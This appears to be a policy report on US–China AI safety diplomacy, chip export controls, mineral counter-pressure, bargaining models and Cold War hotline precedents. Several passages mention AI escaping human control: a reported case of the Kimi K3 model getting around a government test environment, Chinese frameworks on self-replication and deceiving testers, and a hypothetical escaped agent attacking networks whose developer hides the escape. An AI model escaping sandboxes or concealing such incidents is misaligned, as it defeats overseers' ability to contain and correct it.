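Guo rejected a slowdown but acknowledged the danger. On 15 September he called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, argues in the firm's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes the risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

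### What China proposes instead

China wants the United Nations to play the main role in governing AI. Guo said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone. Xi set out China's general position in his Global AI Governance Initiative, which he presented in October 2023, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls. The initiative opposes technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain, so the complaint about chips has been part of China's safety diplomacy from the beginning.

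Beijing has also promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization since 2025, and presents open models as a benefit to poorer countries. These proposals suit China because it has more support among developing countries at the United Nations than in a group of rich democracies, and many of those countries care more about getting AI than about restraining it. But a body of nearly 200 members can't handle an urgent call about an escaped AI agent, so Beijing needs a direct line to Washington for that.

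China has meanwhile begun to restrict exports of its own AI technology. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 new export controls, 23 of them on AI. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would ban the export of AI systems that are very good at writing malicious code, escaping from test environments or copying themselves. Exporters of the most advanced models would need a licence.

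The Commerce Ministry's reasons resemble Washington's. It said that such tools could reach non-state actors and that it wanted to keep AI under human control, according to ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). It also promised nearly automatic licences for open-source releases and easier terms for members of China's new organisation. These terms are more generous than the American rules, but Beijing can no longer argue that restricting technology on security grounds is incompatible with cooperation. Its remaining complaint is about the scope and targets of the American restrictions.

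### Recognition, new controls and the political calendar

Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in Biden's National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first responded coldly to the American proposal for AI talks, partly because it was unhappy with the export controls. He says it agreed to talk after realising that the world expected leadership from the two strongest countries and that talking had little downside. Gewirtz gives the American side's account, but it fits the record, since China protested in Geneva and lost nothing by going.

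The talks attracted Beijing partly because they offered recognition as an equal. The Fudan scholars treat Bessent's phrase "the two AI superpowers" as Washington's first public acknowledgement that China was a peer. *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) argues that Xi can make some commercial concessions if he gains "time, predictability, and recognition". This motive explains why China cares so much about wording and summits, but it explains the incident channel less well, since a government that wants prestige has no obvious reason to promise to report its accidents.

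Beijing's wish to prevent new controls explains more of the detail. The Commerce Ministry described the September exchange in New York as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This meant that the officials who deal with tariffs and export restrictions were also discussing AI, whatever the formal agenda was. Summits also produce understandings that Beijing can cite when it objects to new controls. When Washington issued the rule on rented chips, both Chinese ministries said that it violated the understandings between the leaders.

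Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls" and should negotiate with the friendlier members of Trump's team. This strategy has had mixed results, as the November rule showed.

Xi also has a domestic reason to want calm relations with the United States. Observers expect him to win a fourth term at the Communist Party's leadership congress in 2027, and he is still purging senior officials. A trade war would distract him from both. But this doesn't explain why he would talk about AI in particular. He agreed to the first AI talks in November 2023, when the next congress was still four years away.

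### How seriously Beijing takes AI risk

Much of the evidence for China's concern comes from documents that Chinese officials wrote for Chinese companies. This suggests that the concern is not only diplomatic, since a purely diplomatic concern would show up mainly in speeches to foreigners.

Their warnings about loss of control have become more specific each year. The 2024 national AI safety framework said nobody could rule out a future system that acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, says AI already shows signs of self-improvement and questions whether people will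 be able to predict and control where it leads.

These frameworks are guidance. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that under the latest one, developers should check safety during training, but outside evaluators have no enforceable right to be present. China's binding rules mostly cover AI services offered to the public. Officials can inspect the training data and algorithms, and companies have to label AI-generated content.

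| Evidence | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, 2024 to 2026 | Loss of control, self-improvement, deception of testers | Guidance |
| Rules on generative AI services | Content, training data, registration before release | Binding |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Detecting, blocking and recovering from improper actions | Government policy |
| Safety standard for AI agents | Agent safety | Mandatory once finished; still a draft |
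| Export list, October 2026 | Malicious code, escape, self-replication | Draft; companies must already register exports |

The standard for agents may reveal the most about Beijing's motives, because it is a domestic measure that would cost Chinese companies money and win Beijing little credit abroad. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy with offices in Beijing and Singapore, told reporters that it would be the first of its kind in the world, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Wang Lihong, an official at the internet regulator, warned on 1 September of models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

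Company practice lags behind. In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers signed voluntary safety commitments that included testing their models for dangerous behaviour. Yet Concordia found that only five of the ten leading companies reported any safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. No law requires tests of whether a model could help make chemical or biological weapons. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says in the ChinaTalk interview that Chinese developers' testing for such dangers is far below the American level. He suspects that companies already busy with compulsory checks are reluctant to add voluntary ones.

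Chinese officials also rank the dangers differently. Chen's article puts political security first. He worries about deepfakes of senior officials and foreign spies who use AI to collect secrets, according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*. Washington can't help much with the first and is itself suspected of the second. The two governments want something from each other on a narrower set of problems, mainly criminal hacking and AI agents that escape human control.

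On balance, China's concern about AI safety looks genuine, and stronger than it was at the Geneva talks. It helps explain why China accepted an incident channel, which its interest in recognition and trade bargaining doesn't explain well. But Beijing might still not use the channel honestly. Schaefer thinks that after a major incident at home, China might close itself off, as it did early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and withhold the details.

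### Minerals as counter-pressure

China can restrict supplies too. By US government estimates for 2025, it produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, and it is the leading producer of germanium. Manufacturers use gallium in radar and fast electronics, germanium in night-vision lenses and fibre-optic cable, and antimony in ammunition and flame retardants. Rare earths are a separate group of 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets in motors and missiles.

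An exporter of a controlled mineral has to apply to China's Commerce Ministry for a licence and say who will use the material and for what. In December 2024, the day after Biden's chip restrictions, the ministry retaliated with special rules for exports to the United States. One clause bans exports to American military users. Another required officials, in principle, to refuse licences for gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials, and to examine graphite exports more strictly.

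Beijing suspended the second clause in November 2025. Exporters still needed licences, but they returned to the ordinary licensing procedure, without the presumption of refusal, according to UDN's *陸鬆綁稀土輸美延長兩個月* (2026). Washington made almost the same change for the H200 two months later, and either government can quickly reverse its change.

| Chinese control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
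| Ban on exports to US military users (December 2024) | In force |
| Refusal in principle for gallium, germanium and antimony (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Wider rare-earth restrictions (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Licensing also lets China apply pressure quietly. An official who wants to slow shipments can ask for another document, and no foreign company can prove that the request was political. UDN relays a think tank's claim that China's rare-earth exports to the United States fell by 75 per cent in the year after the truce. The figure is second-hand, and the fall may reflect changes in American buyers' orders, but Bessent complained to He Lifeng about supplies on 6 November. The extension later that month brought no relief on heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium, as World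 Journal's *對美出口關鍵礦產禁令 中宣布延長暫停期* (2026) points out.

### The response to the November rule

China's Commerce Ministry responded to the rule on rented chips within a day, accusing Washington of abusing export controls and interfering in trade between Chinese companies and third countries. It threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. The Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that Washington was applying its laws to other countries' business. In their published remarks, neither ministry threatened to leave the AI talks. The next day Xi urged Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026).

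Beijing could then have retaliated easily by letting the mineral suspension expire on 27 November, which would have restored the refusal in principle. Instead, on 24 November the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension for two months and left the military ban in place, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry's institute, told The Straits Times that China was "having some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted, and that American agencies had different practices. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University likewise attributed the rule to domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles". If Chinese officials agree, they have good reason not to punish Trump for a measure they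 blame on his subordinates.

But Beijing's patience is temporary. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining "a re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next move went further. The new deadline on minerals falls 17 days after the truce expires, so China can see what happens to tariffs before it decides. It had another reason to hesitate a day after the extension, when, according to VOA (2026), Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity. The Commerce Ministry again reserved the right to respond.

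In this episode, China protested loudly over the chip controls and held back the minerals, but it didn't publicly make either the AI Dialogue or the incident channel conditional on relief from the controls. It may still have privately delayed the AI meeting, which would be the form of retaliation with the least downside for China and the hardest for outsiders to detect.

### Whether chips are worth less to Beijing than Americans assume

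In May, Trump said that China had not approved purchases of the H200 "because they chose not to" and that it wanted to develop its own chips. If China can do without the H200, access to American chips might be a poor bargaining tool.

The Fudan scholars object that this account leaves out the American conditions. The compulsory testing in the United States raised fears in China of tampering and hidden access, and paying Washington a share of the sale would have meant accepting its authority over China's supply of computing power. They write that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access. Beijing also had a domestic industry to protect, since Chinese-designed chips made up more than 41 per cent of AI chip shipments in China in 2025.

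Beijing may still not have enough computing power. The October draft would require a licence for any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, as of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached that level, and the largest had used about a fifth of it. The same draft offers easy licences to Chinese companies that build their own data centres abroad. Beijing would have little reason to make that exception if it had computing power to spare.

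Beijing blocked most H200 imports itself, yet it threatened countermeasures when Washington limited the renting of better chips overseas. The threat alone proves little, because governments protest against most restrictions. But Beijing has reasons to prefer renting to importing. Rented chips let Chinese developers work faster without putting American hardware inside China's own networks, and they take fewer domestic customers from Huawei than imports would.

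So the H200 was probably a weak offer, but American chips in general are still a valuable one. Beijing would most want something that makes it less dependent, such as the advanced lithography machines it cannot buy, but those are what Washington is least willing to sell. When a reporter asked on 23 November whether China was negotiating to buy less advanced chips, Guo said only that Beijing had made its position on export controls clear, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*.

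### Whether Beijing is buying time

Harding suspects that China is stalling while its chipmakers catch up. Liu makes a more careful version of this argument, writing that Xi wants time to strengthen his position in the whole relationship, not the AI talks alone. The record fits Harding's suspicion fairly well, since China has endorsed general principles but said little about the incident channel and named no office to run it.

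Washington has been just as slow to name an office, though, and it also gains from delay because American companies need years to open mines and refineries outside China. A pause can serve both countries if each expects to be stronger when it ends.

If China's aim was to hold off new chip controls while it caught up, the AI talks have so far worked poorly, yet Beijing has continued them. Its work on domestic rules for AI agents is also hard to explain as a diplomatic delaying tactic.

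Even if Beijing were talking mainly to gain time, it would have a reason to keep the incident channel open, because it would want prompt warning of an uncontrolled American AI agent in its networks. It would be much less eager to call Washington if the agent were Chinese.

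## How pressure can help or harm a negotiation

On 9 November 2026 Beijing extended the suspension of its wider rare-earth controls by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). In exchange, Washington extended the suspension of one of its own export rules on the same day, also until January. A week later Washington issued the rule on rented chips, apparently without asking Beijing for anything in return. Although this rule was not part of a bargain, it could still affect the AI talks.

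### Five routes from chips to the AI talks

| Route | How it could help | How it could harm | Sign that it is at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining chip | Washington relaxes a rule in exchange for a safety commitment | Beijing holds back a commitment until Washington relaxes a rule | Offers that name both subjects; steps that begin and end on the same dates |
| Evidence about motives | A looser rule shows goodwill | A new rule makes safety talks look like a cover for containment | Officials cite chip rules when they explain why they accept or reject a safety proposal |
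| Grounds for suspending talks | Fear of a walkout makes Washington hold back a rule | Beijing cancels or postpones a meeting | A cancellation soon after a new rule, and a new date once the rule is gone |
| Who attends | Senior trade officials can get decisions from their presidents | Nobody in the room knows how to test a model | Delegation lists, and which ministry announces the meeting |
| What each side discloses | A secure lead lets Washington share more | Developers hide accidents that would reveal where they got their chips | Late or incomplete reports; requests to keep facts from the other side's regulators |

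There is no public sign of bargaining over chips in the AI talks. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, did set a condition for tightening the controls in late November, but it concerned smuggling rather than safety. He said Washington would tighten them if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026).

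The November rule might still have been an attempt to gain leverage. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) points out that Trump often threatens or takes punitive technology measures before he meets Xi. If so, he would be expected to have used the Shenzhen meeting to offer to relax the rule, and nobody has reported such an offer. The pressure on the Commerce Department over the Megaspeed scandal also explains the timing.

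Controls can also affect the talks by changing what each government believes about the other. Any government can say that it cares about safety without giving anything up, but a chip rule reduces American companies' sales, so Beijing has reason to treat the rule as a better guide to what Washington wants. George Chen of The Asia Group said before the Shenzhen summit that a move from "strategic stability to strategic containment" would be a big shift and that Beijing was watching for it, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*.

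The US approval of H200 chip sales to China did not reassure Beijing, which apparently takes new restrictions as hostile without taking looser rules as friendly. Chinese officials also learn little about Trump's intentions from a new restriction if they blame it on quarrels between American departments.

Beijing could also suspend the talks, as it has suspended military talks because of disputes over Taiwan. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council says export controls upset Beijing more than practically anything else at the moment, "other than maybe Taiwan". But China has never announced that it was cancelling an AI meeting because of a chip rule.

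The talks came closest to a suspension in November, when a planned session did not visibly take place. HeadTopics reports that, according to three people briefed on the preparations, the two sides had planned to discuss safeguards against AI misuse around the Shenzhen summit. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* (2026) also said that a first AI dialogue on safety was expected, and that the chip dispute might affect it. In the end, Trump said that he and Xi favoured safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" but had not discussed what this meant, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

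The rule issued on 16 November may have spoiled a planned meeting, but it can't be the reason the incident channel was not ready by then. People familiar with the discussions said in mid-November that the channel was not yet working and that officials were relying on direct contacts between senior figures.

There is better evidence that pressure affects who attends. The two governments have discussed export restrictions in their trade talks since 2025, and in 2026 they added AI to the same meetings. In Shenzhen, Trump was flanked by Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had both helped draft the new rule, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

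Such officials can get a promise approved quickly, but they can't judge whether a test of a model is any good. The chip dispute is probably only part of the reason they lead the talks, since Trump trusts Bessent with much of his China policy anyway. If the trade talks broke down in January and the AI meetings then stopped too, without any quarrel over AI, that would show the AI meetings had depended on the trade talks.

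Disclosure may matter most once the incident channel works. If a Chinese company's AI agent escaped from a data centre in Malaysia and started breaking into American networks, Beijing would have to tell the Americans where the agent was running, and perhaps on how many chips, to help them stop it. If the data centre was supplying more computing power than the November rule allows without a licence, that warning would also give BIS the evidence to cut the company off. The company would then have a strong reason not to report the escape, even to its own government. Some companies already had a similar reason because they used smuggled chips, but this kind of rental was legal before November, so the rule has created a new reason to hide such accidents.

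The controls could also make Washington more willing to talk. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve AI discussions. If the controls help preserve that lead, they may have helped start the talks. But Trump said in September that a leader doesn't open up its technology, which suggests that the lead makes him more willing to hold talks than to share technology.

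### When tying issues together works

The bargaining route is a form of linkage, and a small example shows when it helps. The example uses invented numbers for what each government gains or loses compared with having no agreement. A government accepts any package that gives it more than zero.

The incident channel is worth 3 to the United States and 2 to China, because both want to be able to tell an accident from an attack. Looser chip rules are worth −6 to the United States and 5 to China.

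| Package | United States | China | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel alone | 3 | 2 | Both accept |
| Looser chip rules alone | −6 | 5 | Washington refuses |
| Channel and looser chip rules | 3 − 6 = −3 | 2 + 5 = 7 | Washington refuses |
| Both, plus a Chinese concession worth 7 to the US and −2 to China | −3 + 7 = 4 | 7 − 2 = 5 | Both accept |

An AI safety channel is acceptable to both governments on its own, but not if Beijing ties it to looser chip export controls. That broader deal becomes acceptable if China also offers something that the United States badly wants and China can easily give up. Reliable export licences for rare earths might be such a concession, since American factories need the metals and Chinese companies earn money by selling them.

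Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett argued in *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* (1979) that two governments that would gain unequally from separate agreements can both gain from combining them. James Sebenius added in *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983) that bringing in another issue can also prevent an agreement that was within reach. Paul Poast's *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012) found that offers of trade concessions made agreement more likely in European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945.

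In the last package in the example, both governments would accept the exchange of looser chip rules for the Chinese concession even without the channel, since the United States would gain 1 and China 3. They could therefore make that exchange in their trade talks, set up the channel separately, and end up with the same 4 and 5. Tying the two together gains nothing here, and it adds the risk that a dispute over minerals will delay the warning channel.

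### When it pays to hold the channel hostage

Now suppose that Beijing refuses to set up the channel until Washington loosens its chip rules. If Washington gives in, China gets 7. If Washington refuses, China gets nothing, although it could have had 2 by accepting the channel alone. If *p* is the chance that Washington gives in, withholding the channel pays only when

7*p* > 2, or *p* > 2/7, which is about 29 per cent.

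Washington would loosen its export controls in exchange for the channel only if it valued the channel above 6, which is what it would lose by loosening them. It values the channel at 3. If Beijing knew this, it would see no chance of looser controls and would accept the channel without them. Beijing would hold out only if it saw a better than 2-in-7 chance that Washington secretly valued the channel above 6.

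Withholding a modest agreement gives a government little leverage, because the other side won't make a large concession to get it. The leverage grows with the importance of the agreement. After a serious accident with an AI agent, for example, Washington might value a channel with Beijing enough to loosen its chip export controls to get it.

But Beijing would probably value the channel more by then too, so withholding it would risk more. If the channel is worth *c* to China and looser rules are still worth 5, withholding makes sense only when its chance of success, *p*, is greater than *c*/(*c* + 5). With *c* at 10, that chance would have to be better than two-thirds. The agreements most vulnerable to this tactic are those that Washington values much more than Beijing does. One might be a promise that Chinese developers will not publish the weights of models able to carry out large cyberattacks.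 This would protect many American networks but hurt Chinese companies that rely on open releases. Such a promise might also be worth trading chips for, so linkage could help there.

Stalling needs much less optimism than refusing. Suppose Beijing can hold out for a few months and then set up the channel anyway, having lost only a quarter of its value. If Washington refuses to pay, China still gets 1.5. Stalling then pays when

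7*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) > 2, or *p* > 1/11.

A 9 per cent chance of relief from chip export controls is enough to make delay worthwhile for Beijing. This could explain why it has been slow to set up the channel for AI safety talks, although Washington has been just as slow.

Tighter controls give China more reason to withhold talks as leverage. If a new rule raises the value of relief to China from 5 to 8, the chance of success needed to justify refusing talks falls from 2/7 to 2/10. But a ban that the president couldn't lift, like the one before Congress, would remove this incentive by cutting the chance of success to zero.

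Among other simplifications, the example treats each government as a single person with fixed values. A chip rule hurts some Chinese companies and helps others, so how much Beijing values looser rules depends on whose interests it puts first. The day after the US released the November rule, shares in the AI developer MiniMax fell by as much as 6.5 per cent, while those of the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 per cent, The Business Times reports.

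The model also assumes that both sides keep a deal, although Washington could not take back exported chips if Beijing broke it. It covers only one round of bargaining. If Washington made a concession once, Beijing would have reason to demand another for the next safety measure, so Washington might refuse a deal even when the channel was worth somewhat more than 6.

### The exchange of late 2025

Washington and Beijing exchanged export restrictions in the autumn of 2025. On 29 September, the US Bureau of Industry and Security announced what trade lawyers call the Affiliates Rule. Until then, a company on the Entity List could often get American goods through a subsidiary that was not on it. The new rule automatically applied the same restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for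 Affiliates*, 2025). Ten days later, China announced wider controls on rare earths, which applied worldwide.

Within weeks, both governments agreed to suspend their measures. Negotiators settled terms in Kuala Lumpur, and Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China's State Council announced that day that Washington would suspend its rule for a year. China would suspend its October controls in turn, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The law firm Wiley's *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal* says Washington agreed to its suspension in return for China's.

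BIS, part of the Commerce Department, wrote the Affiliates Rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent announced its suspension in a television interview two days before the White House published the terms, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff (2025). He had therefore bargained away a Commerce Department rule a year before he began to lead the AI talks, which gives a precedent to Chinese officials who hope he can do it again.

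The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set its suspended affiliates rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless it acted. Washington would therefore not have to announce a new restriction if China broke its word, and both governments had a reason to keep bargaining as the date approached. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then moved the end of the suspension to 10 January 2027, the day the trade truce and China's suspension of its rare-earth controls also run out. The matching dates are what one would expect if the two governments were trading one restriction for another.

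Washington may have given up little by suspending the Affiliates Rule for a year. BIS estimated that the suspension would mean only 245 fewer licence applications. That figure understates the effect, since many companies don't apply when they expect a refusal, but it suggests that the rule was easier to trade away than the chip limits, which the deal didn't change.

The deal also left room for disagreement about what each side had promised. The White House claimed that China's new general licences meant the "de facto removal" of mineral controls imposed since 2023. A year later, in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, said China's latest extension continued a suspension and was "not an elimination of China's export-control regime".

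The Business Times describes a broader, tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying minerals. American officials complained that magnets were arriving too slowly, and then Washington issued the rule on rented chips. Because the understanding was unwritten, each side could accuse the other of breaking it without having to prove it.

The written bargain survived the new rule. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that Beijing even extended its separate suspension of the ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the US, hours after Trump had helped Jensen Huang return to the top of Nvidia. Beijing may have expected Huang's return to lead to looser rules, which would have given it another reason to be patient.

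The 2025 deal shows that the United States will bargain over export controls when China offers something the American economy needs. It shows much less about AI safety, which does not appear in the White House's published list of commitments, though that list covers everything from soybeans to the chemicals used to make fentanyl. The fentanyl clause is the nearest parallel to a safety agreement because China promised to stop a danger to the public, but in return Washington cut a tariff by 10 percentage points rather than easing a technology control.

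### What happened to the AI talks after each control

If the controls strongly helped or harmed the AI talks, the dates might show it. The table leaves out smaller rules and includes one major loosening of the controls for comparison.

| Date and control | AI talks in the following months | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022: first broad chip controls | None, and none had been planned | No AI forum existed; relations worsened after the balloon incident of February 2023 |
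| 17 October 2023: density test added | Presidents agreed to AI talks after four weeks; Geneva meeting after seven months | Both wanted a successful summit |
| 7 May 2024: Huawei suppliers lose licences | Geneva meeting went ahead a week later; no second round; Lima statement in November | US election |
| 2 December 2024: memory controls, 140 Entity List additions | None | Biden left office seven weeks later |
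| January 2025: foundry checks and Diffusion Rule | None | New president |
| April 2025: licence requirement for the H20 | None | Tariff war |
| 29 September 2025: Affiliates Rule | None; both sides suspended export restrictions in November | Trade took priority |
| January 2026: easier licensing for the H200 | Presidents agreed to an AI dialogue in May | Release of Mythos; state visit to Beijing |
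| 31 May 2026: licence requirement confirmed for Chinese subsidiaries abroad | New York talks and agreement on the incident channel in September | Xi's visit to Washington |
| 16 November 2026: rule on rented chips | Presidents discussed AI three days later; no session of the AI Dialogue announced by early December | Slow preparations; crowded summit |

The long gap in official AI talks could suggest that export controls harm them. Washington tightened its rules four times between December 2024 and September 2025, and the talks didn't resume until after the trade truce and the easing of terms for the H200. But the gap began with a change of president, and the truce also lowered tariffs and freed minerals, in addition to suspending an export rule. The calmer relationship may have produced both the looser chip policy and the AI talks.

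Xi seems to have agreed to AI talks in November 2023 in spite of a major tightening of chip export controls four weeks earlier. By Gewirtz's account, the controls at first made Beijing less keen on the idea, though the timing can be cited as evidence that pressure led China to negotiate.

The table shows that tighter US controls do not always stop Beijing from discussing AI. Beijing went to Geneva a week after the Huawei decision, and Xi met Trump three days after the rule on rented chips. Beijing also does not always need a concession on chips before it agrees to talk, since it got none before the Woodside summit.

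Ten rows are too few to measure the size of the effect, though. Washington has issued controls so often that about 40 of the 50 months since October 2022 fell within six months of a tightening. Almost any development in the AI talks, good or bad, therefore came soon after one. Washington also times controls around summits, sometimes holding a rule back until a meeting is over, so the periods with and without new controls differ in other ways.

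A single case, such as the missing November session, adds little evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the new rule either had no effect or did serious harm, cutting the chance that an announced session would take place from 60 per cent to 30 per cent. The chance of seeing no session would then be 40 per cent if the rule had no effect and 70 per cent if it did harm. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely should, after seeing no session, be only about 64 per cent confident that the rule did harm.

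Counting meetings would also miss the effects of pressure on what each side discloses and who attends, which can weaken talks even when they go ahead on schedule. Detecting these effects would require delegation lists, which outsiders have only in part, and some record of what each side told the other about an actual incident, which outsiders don't have.

January may offer a better test of whether the rule on rented chips is delaying the talks. BIS could suspend the rule as part of a deal to extend the truce, much as it suspended the Affiliates Rule six weeks after announcing it. If a full session of AI specialists soon followed, the rule would look more like an obstacle, especially if Chinese officials had named it as one. If the session took place with the rule still in force, the delay probably had more to do with preparation than with chips.

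## Precedents from US–Soviet arms control under trade restrictions

The United States has limited China's supply of AI chips for only four years, and the two countries have held few talks on AI in that time. The Cold War is a longer example of a country restricting a rival's trade while negotiating with it. The United States and its allies controlled technology sales to the Soviet Union from 1950 until its breakup in 1991. During those decades, American and Soviet officials set up a hotline, agreed on rules for their warships and accepted several limits on nuclear weapons. They also broke off talks more than once, and the record shows what prompted each break.

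### The Western embargo

The allies coordinated their restrictions through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It began work on 1 January 1950 and by 1953 included the United States, Canada, Japan and most of NATO's European members. No treaty bound the members, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. Their officials met in Paris every week, in secret, and kept lists of weapons, nuclear materials and civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. To sell a banned item to a communist country, a company needed an exception approved by every member.

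The embargo list reached 285 items in 1952, during the Korean War, and had about 150 in the 1970s. The list hardly changed during that decade's détente, when relations improved, but the value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. American companies accounted for about half of the exceptions between 1971 and 1975, although the United States was known as the strictest member.

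After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan at the end of 1979, the United States began refusing the Soviet Union exceptions to export controls, a policy it kept until 1989. The controls were therefore fairly loose in the 1970s and strict in the 1980s, and the two countries reached nuclear agreements in both decades.

### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963, their representatives signed a memorandum in Geneva on a direct link between Washington and Moscow. The link used teleprinters because written messages leave less room for misunderstanding than phone calls through interpreters. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward". The Americans wanted to reserve it for emergencies that moved too fast for ordinary diplomacy, according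 to *Hotline*, a reference page from the Federation of American Scientists.

The hotline opened on 30 August 1963, ten weeks after the signing. By early December 2026 the AI incident channel had been pending for about as long, but the 1963 negotiators had less left to settle, because they had signed an annex specifying the cable route and the machines. A later upgrade to the hotline was slower. The two governments agreed in 1971 to add satellite circuits, which began working only in 1978.

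The next upgrade to the hotline shows how a warning channel can coexist with a technology embargo. In May 1983, President Ronald Reagan proposed adding fax machines so that the leaders could send each other maps and charts. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) required Washington to sell Moscow, at cost, the fax terminals, the disk drives and the microprocessors that encrypted the messages. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 99-85* (1985) then authorised the Defense Department to deliver the equipment, while Washington was still refusing to let Moscow buy advanced computers. The two governments avoided a dispute over the embargo by writing a narrow, specific exemption for equipment that made both of them safer.

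The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated an upgrade to their hotline in four rounds between August 1983 and July 1984. The hotline talks continued even though, between the first and second rounds, a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board and Soviet negotiators walked out of separate talks on nuclear missiles.

### Moscow, May 1972

US–Soviet arms control talks came under the greatest pressure in the spring of 1972. American bombers accidentally hit four Soviet merchant ships in April. On 8 May, President Richard Nixon responded to a North Vietnamese offensive by announcing that he was bombing Hanoi and mining the harbour of Haiphong, through which the Soviet Union supplied North Vietnam. He was due in Moscow on 22 May to meet the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev.

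Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had expected heavier bombing to make Moscow cancel the summit. He even suggested that Washington cancel first to avoid the humiliation, according to the Reagan Library's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985), a formerly secret history by State Department historians. Moscow did not cancel. The Soviet trade minister replied "Was there any doubt?" when a reporter asked him on 11 May, just after he had seen Nixon, whether the summit was still on.

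There had been some doubt that the summit would go ahead. In *Kremlin Politics* (1972), a memorandum written during the summit, CIA analysts inferred from postponed trips and the silence of the Soviet press that the leadership had argued for about a week. Brezhnev then called an unscheduled meeting of the party's central committee to endorse his position, and demoted Petro Shelest, the Ukrainian party chief who had led the opposition to détente. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, said that the leaders never seriously considered cancelling. He was closer to the events than the analysts, but Brezhnev would hardly have needed the meeting if nobody had objected.

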